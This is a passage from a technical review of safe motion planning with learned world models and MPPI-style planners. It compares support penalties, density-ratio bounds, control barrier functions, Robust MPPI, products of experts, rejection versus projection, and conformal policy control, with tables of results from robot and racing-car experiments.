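A planner that uses several models can still favor a risky plan. *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control* (Abraham, Handa and colleagues, 2020) runs MPPI in many simulators with different masses, frictions or hinge positions, and multiplies each sample's weight by the likelihood of its simulator. Suppose one plan has a cost of 0 in one of five equally likely simulators and 10 in the other four, while another has a cost of 3 in all five. At λ = 1, the first plan gets 80% of the weight. Scoring each plan by its average cost plus one standard deviation would instead favor the second plan, with a score of 3 against 12.

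Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall, all with 30 rounds of CEM except where noted.

| Remedy | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Clip actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop after the best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Penalize actions that don't match the predicted movement | 76% |
| Correct the position labels and fine-tune the model | 82% |

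The disagreement penalty probably did poorly because of the faulty labels. If all five predictors learned from the same wrong positions, they would agree on a wrong prediction.

The method in the fifth row trains a small network to estimate, from two consecutive states, the total of the actions between them. The planner then adds a penalty when this total differs from that of the actions it planned. The world model doesn't need to change. The method also raised MPPI's success rate on Wall from 56% to 94% with another world model, JEPA-WM. It didn't significantly help any of the planners that had rarely lost solved problems, and the success rate of one of them fell from 67% to 52%.

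### Support penalties

A *support penalty* raises the cost of plans that are unusual in the data, as MOSAIC's support cost does. It depends on what the engineer compares with the data, not on whether several models disagree. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimizing the predicted distance to a goal doesn't keep the actions or the predicted states near the training data. Its remedy adds a second goal term based on quantities decoded from the predicted state and moves the finished plan's actions back into an allowed range.

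A support penalty should score the whole sequence of actions together with the scene in which it starts. The predicted final state alone is a poor test, because the search has already made it look like the goal. When Tian and colleagues tried to identify failed plans from the distance between that state and the nearest training example, they did no better than guessing. Checking actions one at a time isn't enough either, because individually ordinary actions can form a sequence that the model mispredicts. On a cube-moving task, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the recorded range, yet the planner failed on 16% of the problems it had previously solved.

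### Training on the planner's own plans

Another remedy is to execute the planned actions and add the outcomes to the training data, so that the model learns about the regions the search visits. Agrawal and colleagues tried this for gradient planning, using a simulator to supply the true outcomes. Success on PointMaze rose from 68% to 88%, but it stayed at 76% on block pushing and 80% on Wall, and the difference between predicted and achieved cost didn't shrink.

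They had more success with *adversarial training*. This method makes small changes to the recorded actions and encoded states, chosen to cause the largest prediction errors, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. It raised the success rate to 98%, 92% and 96% on the same three tasks. They explain that it smooths the cost as a function of the actions, leaving fewer false minima for gradient descent to find. The comparison suggests that extra data from the planner won't always remove the errors that a search exploits.

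Training on real plans also requires a robot to execute doubtful plans to find out what they do, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so near breakable objects. Better sensors avoid this problem. Higuera and colleagues added touch to camera images, which made predicted object movements more realistic and raised success on real-robot tasks by up to 35%.

### Accurate predictions and careful behaviour

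A density-ratio bound limits prediction errors for the same reason that it limits harm. Let e(V) be the difference between the predicted and achieved cost of plan V. Its absolute value is never negative, so if no plan becomes more than C times as likely as under the reference distribution H, then

E_F[|e(V)|] ≤ C · E_H[|e(V)|].

A stronger limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_F[|e(V)|] ≤ √(C · E_H[e(V)²]).

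If the model's root-mean-square error on reference plans is 0.02 and C is 100, the average error on the plans the planner chooses is at most 0.2. An engineer can estimate the model's error on reference plans from recordings left out of training, which is much easier than establishing the reference's unmodelled harm, since nobody has a test for that. A starting distribution doesn't limit the average error of the planner's choices, just as it doesn't limit their harm.

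The error bound can hold even when the demonstrators are careless. Suppose the recordings come from people in a hurry, who break the glass in half of their reaches. The world model is trained on hundreds of falling glasses and learns to predict the falls accurately. A planner that stays near these recordings will achieve roughly the cost it predicted, but it may break the glass every time.

Careful demonstrators create the opposite problem. If they never touch the glass, the model has no examples of what happens when a hand hits it. When the planner considers actions unlike those recorded, the model may predict that the hand passes through the glass without damaging it, or that the glass stops the hand. Even a penalty for broken glasses could then offer no protection, because the model wouldn't predict the breakage.

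It therefore makes sense to train the world model and the prior on different data. The world model benefits from varied recordings, including clumsy reaches and deliberate accidents in a laboratory, but the prior should be fitted only to behaviour that people have reason to trust. A prior fitted to all of the world model's training data can keep plans where the model's predictions are accurate, but the accidents would also count as normal behaviour.

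As the world model's prediction errors shrink, an engineer can let the planner move further from the recordings without losing accuracy. The planner still needs just as much protection against unmodelled harm, because better predictions don't add the glass to the cost function.

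## Constraints and shields as the carriers of safety

Control engineers list the conditions a robot must avoid, such as having its hand within 6 cm of the glass, and add a mechanism to keep the robot out of them whatever the planner samples. They seldom ask whether the sampling distribution itself is safe. For a harm on the list, the mechanism can protect much better than staying near human behaviour.

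### A barrier around the safe set

A *control barrier function* h is positive when the robot is inside a declared safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller has to limit how fast h falls:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − β) h(x_k),

where x_k is the robot's state at step k and β lies between zero and one. Suppose h is the distance to the edge and β is 0.2. A hand 10 cm from the edge may then come no closer than 8 cm after one step and 6.4 cm after two, so it never crosses. If a knock pushes the hand outside, h becomes negative, and the same condition brings it back toward the edge.

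*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (Yin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) introduces Shield-MPPI, which applies the condition twice. First, the cost includes a penalty proportional to any shortfall in h, so plans that approach the edge too fast get less weight when MPPI averages the plans. The average may still break the condition, so a repair step then adjusts its first few commands along the gradient that reduces the shortfall. The repair runs for a fixed number of steps to keep up with the robot, and it may stop before the condition is met. Yin and colleagues call it an effective heuristic.

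They tested the planner on a one-fifth-scale racing car, with the track as the safe set. The table gives results from simulations with random disturbances and a deliberately poor cost function.

| Controller | Crash rate | Collisions per lap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield-MPPI | 2% | 0.13 | 5.04 m/s |
| Covariance-steering MPC | 8% | 0.14 | 4.72 m/s |
| Risk-aware MPPI | 15% | 0.38 | 5.13 m/s |
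| MPPI with perfect tracking | 31% | 0.74 | 4.94 m/s |
| MPPI | 46% | 1.02 | 4.90 m/s |

The fourth controller is hypothetical, with a car that always ends up exactly where the planner predicted. It still crashed in 31% of runs, which suggests that the poor cost function caused many of the crashes. On a real car driving over bumps, Shield-MPPI averaged 4.61 m/s with only 20 samples per decision, compared with 4.30 m/s for standard MPPI with 10,000. The researchers observed no collisions in these trials.

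### Barriers that are too weak or too strict

The proof that the robot stays in the safe set assumes that some available command always satisfies the condition. Shield-MPPI's barrier for the car depends only on its distance from the centre line, so it can be positive when a crash is already unavoidable. For example, a car that is 10 cm inside the edge and sliding outward at 2 m/s needs 25 cm to stop the slide, even if its tyres can slow it at 8 m/s².

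Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, acknowledge that many such planners, including Shield-MPPI, use barriers without this property, which invalidates the guarantee. They instead start from a known driving policy and define the barrier by the worst violation that would ever occur if the car followed that policy from its current state. A suitable command then always exists, because the policy supplies one. But because an endless future can't be simulated, they estimate the worst violation with a neural network, and proving that the network is a valid barrier may be intractable.

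The learned barrier still prevented many crashes. In simulations at a target speed of 12 m/s with 30 samples per decision, the planner with the learned barrier had a crash rate of 4%, compared with 46% for Shield-MPPI and 98% for MPPI. The researchers also tested the planners on a real car with a cost function that rewarded crashing. MPPI drove into the nearest boundary and Shield-MPPI crashed at the first turn, but the planner with the learned barrier completed ten laps without a collision. A good barrier can therefore protect against a specified harm even when the cost function rewards it.

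A barrier can also be too strict. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) runs a filter inside every simulated plan and again before execution. At each step, the filter replaces the proposed command with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier conditions. An earlier planner of this kind merged several barriers into one smooth function that is always below the smallest of them. When two obstacles are equally close, the merged barrier can block a gap that the robot could safely pass through.

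Coker and Cui predicted when this would happen, and none of the 1,050 simulated runs below their threshold passed through the gap. Drawing more samples can't help, because the filter has removed every plan that uses the gap. Their own filter avoids the problem by enforcing a separate condition for each barrier close to the minimum. There were no safety violations in their 4,950 gap tests with either method. The formal guarantee holds only in continuous time, and it requires the filter to find a command that satisfies all the conditions at once.

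### Robust MPPI and unexpected disturbances

A bump can throw a car so far off course that adding noise to its previous plan produces no good options. Gandhi, Vlahov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, address this by simulating two copies of the car. The *real* copy starts from the car's measured state, while the *nominal* copy ignores disturbances and starts from a state the planner can choose. In every simulated plan, a tracking controller steers the real copy toward the nominal one, so the samples include the corrections the car will make.

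At each step, the planner picks the nominal state closest to the real one among candidates whose free energy is below a threshold α, typically the cost of a crash. Free energy here means the soft minimum of the cost from MPPI's derivation, with noise around zero control as the reference. Gandhi and colleagues then bound the real car's free energy at the next step:

next free energy < α + 2E + (L_φ γ^T + L_q (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)) · d.

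Here E bounds the sampling error, T is the number of steps in the plan, and L_q and L_φ bound how steeply the running and final costs change with the state. The tracking controller must shrink the gap between the two copies by a factor of γ < 1 at every step. The distance d is the sum of the car's movement in one step, the current gap and the largest possible disturbance. The published formula omits the disturbance, although the preceding line of the proof includes it. Subtracting the current free energy from both sides gives the bound on its growth.

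Slow tracking makes the bound loose. With 100 steps, d = 0.5 m, L_q = 1 per metre and no final cost, the last term rises from 5 at γ = 0.9 to 32 at γ = 0.99. The cost can't jump at a collision, so Gandhi and colleagues use steep slopes instead. Steeper slopes also loosen the bound.

In simulations, the bound was useful with a tracking controller that provably closes the gap, but that controller was too slow to run in real time. With a faster controller based on linear approximations, the bound was far above the actual growth. The real car used the faster one. Over about 15 laps, Robust MPPI averaged 5.83 m/s and standard MPPI 5.77 m/s, but Robust MPPI's laps were 0.4 seconds slower because it took a longer path.

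The bound limits the growth of cost, so it covers a crash only because the cost penalizes crashing.

### Multiplying by a distribution of feasible actions

Constraints can also shape the distribution from which the planner draws its samples. *Sampling-Based Constrained Motion Planning with Products of Experts* (Razmjoo, Xue et al., 2024) multiplies MPPI's Gaussian by a second distribution that is close to one for feasible actions and close to zero for the rest. Under this combination, called a *product of experts*, an action is likely to be sampled only if it has appreciable probability under both distributions.

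A *tensor train* represents the second distribution by compressing a very large table of values into a chain of small ones. It is built by evaluating the constraints, so it needs no demonstrations. The table compares success rates for standard MPPI, MPPI with each sample moved to the feasible region, and products that use either a normalizing flow or a tensor train.

| Task | Samples | MPPI | Moved samples | Flow | Tensor train |
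|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles on a plane | 16 | 46% | 70% | 74% | 96% |
| | 512 | 93% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Stay between two spheres | 16 | 73% | 73% | 75% | 100% |
| | 512 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Stay between two waves | 16 | 31% | 38% | 38% | 100% |
| | 512 | 55% | 68% | 65% | 100% |

Razmjoo and colleagues give two reasons for the flow's weaker results. First, the flow draws Gaussian noise around the current plan in its input space, and converting the noise back into actions distorts it, so the samples no longer centre on the plan. Second, a flow's density falls smoothly, so it gives some probability to actions just outside the feasible region. The flow and the tensor train performed more similarly in pushing tasks. With 64 samples, the flow pushed a mustard bottle to its target in 90% of trials and the tensor train in 91%.

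A feasible action isn't always safe. In the pushing tasks, an action counted as feasible if it moved the object or brought the robot closer to it, so the second distribution made the search efficient but not safer. The tensor train also becomes hard to build when the state and action together have many dimensions, because the method used in these tests starts from the full table.

### Listed and unlisted harms

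| Approach | What it needs | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | A declared safe set, an accurate model and a command that always satisfies the condition | The robot stays in the safe set |
| Robust MPPI | Bounded disturbances, fast tracking and a cost without jumps | A limit on the growth of free energy |
| Product of experts | A test for feasible actions | Feasible samples, if the learned distribution is exact |
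| Safe reference | Careful demonstrators and a density-ratio bound | Expected harm of any kind is at most C times the reference's |

The barrier has a clear advantage against harms that an engineer has listed. Careful people hit the glass in 0.26% of swings, so a planner with a density-ratio bound of 77 could hit it in up to 20% of swings. If the engineer lists the glass as an obstacle and the barrier's assumptions hold, the robot never hits it. The engineer can check much of this from geometry and dynamics, without collecting millions of demonstrations.

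The barrier may not prevent harms it wasn't designed to cover. The racing car's barrier measures only the car's distance from the centre line, so a dog sitting on that line wouldn't change its value. A safe reference still limits this kind of harm if the demonstrators drove around dogs and the reference distribution reproduces that behaviour. The reference's bound on harm also holds when the world model is wrong, whereas a dangerous command can pass a barrier check if the model mispredicts the result.

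Some constraints reduce harms that nobody listed individually. Limiting a robot hand's speed to a quarter of its usual value cuts its energy on impact to one sixteenth, whatever it hits. A limit on contact force could protect many fragile objects. But such limits wouldn't stop a robot from slowly pouring hot water from a kettle over someone's hand.

### Rejection keeps the ratio bound

One way to combine constraints with a safe reference is *rejection*, in which the planner draws plans from the reference and discards those that violate a constraint. If a fraction A of the reference's plans pass, each surviving plan becomes 1/A times as likely as it was under the reference. With A = 0.8, that factor is 1.25, and a 0.1-quantilizer applied to the survivors makes any plan at most 12.5 times as likely as it was under the reference. The engineer can estimate A from the share of sampled plans that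 are accepted, without a test for harms the constraints don't cover.

If few plans pass, the factor becomes large. The planner can keep it at N or below by capping the total number of draws at N and executing one of the plans that pass. If none pass, it needs a safe fallback, such as stopping or asking for help.

*Projection* instead moves each violating plan to the nearest permitted one, which can invalidate the ratio bound. Suppose careful people swing 20 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a new constraint forbids swings above 22 cm because of a shelf. About 34% of their swings would exceed the limit.

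| | Swings in the last millimetre before the limit |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.7% |
| After rejection | 1.1% |
| After projection | 35% |

Projection makes this narrow band 48 times as likely, and the factor grows without limit as the band narrows. If a cable hung at exactly 22 cm, people would seldom touch it, but the robot would touch it in about a third of its reaches. Razmjoo and colleagues observe the same accumulation at the boundary and argue that it limits exploration. Coker and Cui's filter is also a projection, applied to one command at a time.

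Projection onto a new constraint changes the reference's behaviour, so the record of people operating the robot doesn't show whether the new behaviour is safe. Clamping commands at an actuator's limit doesn't have this problem, because the same limit applied to those people and the record already includes its effects.

A weaker bound still holds after projection if the filter rarely alters reference plans. Let μ be the probability of unlisted harm under the reference, and v the share of reference plans that the filter would alter. If a planner with a density-ratio bound of C draws a plan and then filters it, the probability of unlisted harm is at most C(μ + v), even if every altered plan is harmful. With μ at one in a million, v at one in 10,000 and C = 100, the bound is 1.01%. Rejecting the same plans before applying the ratio bound lowers it to about 0.01%.

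It therefore makes sense to reject plans during the search and keep a filter for emergencies, when the robot can't wait for another sample. Reducing unnecessary interventions by the filter would also help. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tries to do this by searching more effectively for safe command sequences, but its guarantee about interventions depends on the distribution it samples from.

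It also matters whether safety is enforced on whole plans or at each step. Suppose half the reference's plans enter an open room and half enter a narrow corridor, where only one command in ten avoids a collision at each of the next nine steps. Rejecting whole plans leaves almost none in the corridor and makes each surviving plan about twice as likely as under the reference. The product of experts rescales the distribution separately at every step, so half the samples still go through the corridor, and each collision-free plan there becomes a billion times as likely as under the reference.

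*Safe Beyond the Horizon* handles this better by replacing each failed sample with a copy of a surviving one, so samples move from the corridor to the room. With enough samples, this approximates rejecting whole plans. With 40 samples, the method reached the same collision rate as ordinary sampling did with 190. But the planner still averages the surviving samples, so the plan it executes may itself be forbidden.

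### Choosing the ratio from a declared risk

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a declared constraint to choose how far an optimized policy may depart from a safe one. The user sets the highest acceptable average rate of violations. The method estimates the violation rate at different density-ratio limits by reweighting the safe policy's recorded actions. It starts with the strictest limit and loosens it only while the estimated rate, with an allowance for limited data, stays within the user's maximum. It then draws actions from the resulting policy by rejection sampling.

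Prinster and colleagues prove that, under certain stability conditions, this controls the declared risk with a finite number of records. They tested it on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, and found that moderate risk control could improve performance by avoiding wasted trials.

The resulting ratio limit may still be far too loose for unlisted harms. Suppose the records show whether a robot hit the table but not whether it broke a glass. If the optimized policy always reaches through the glass and never touches the table, calibration on those records would not restrict it. An engineer would therefore need a separate ceiling on the final density ratio, based on the safe policy's total harm rate. If inspections put that rate below 0.016%, a ceiling of ten would keep unlisted harm below 0.16% even when the declared constraint allowed a larger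 ratio.
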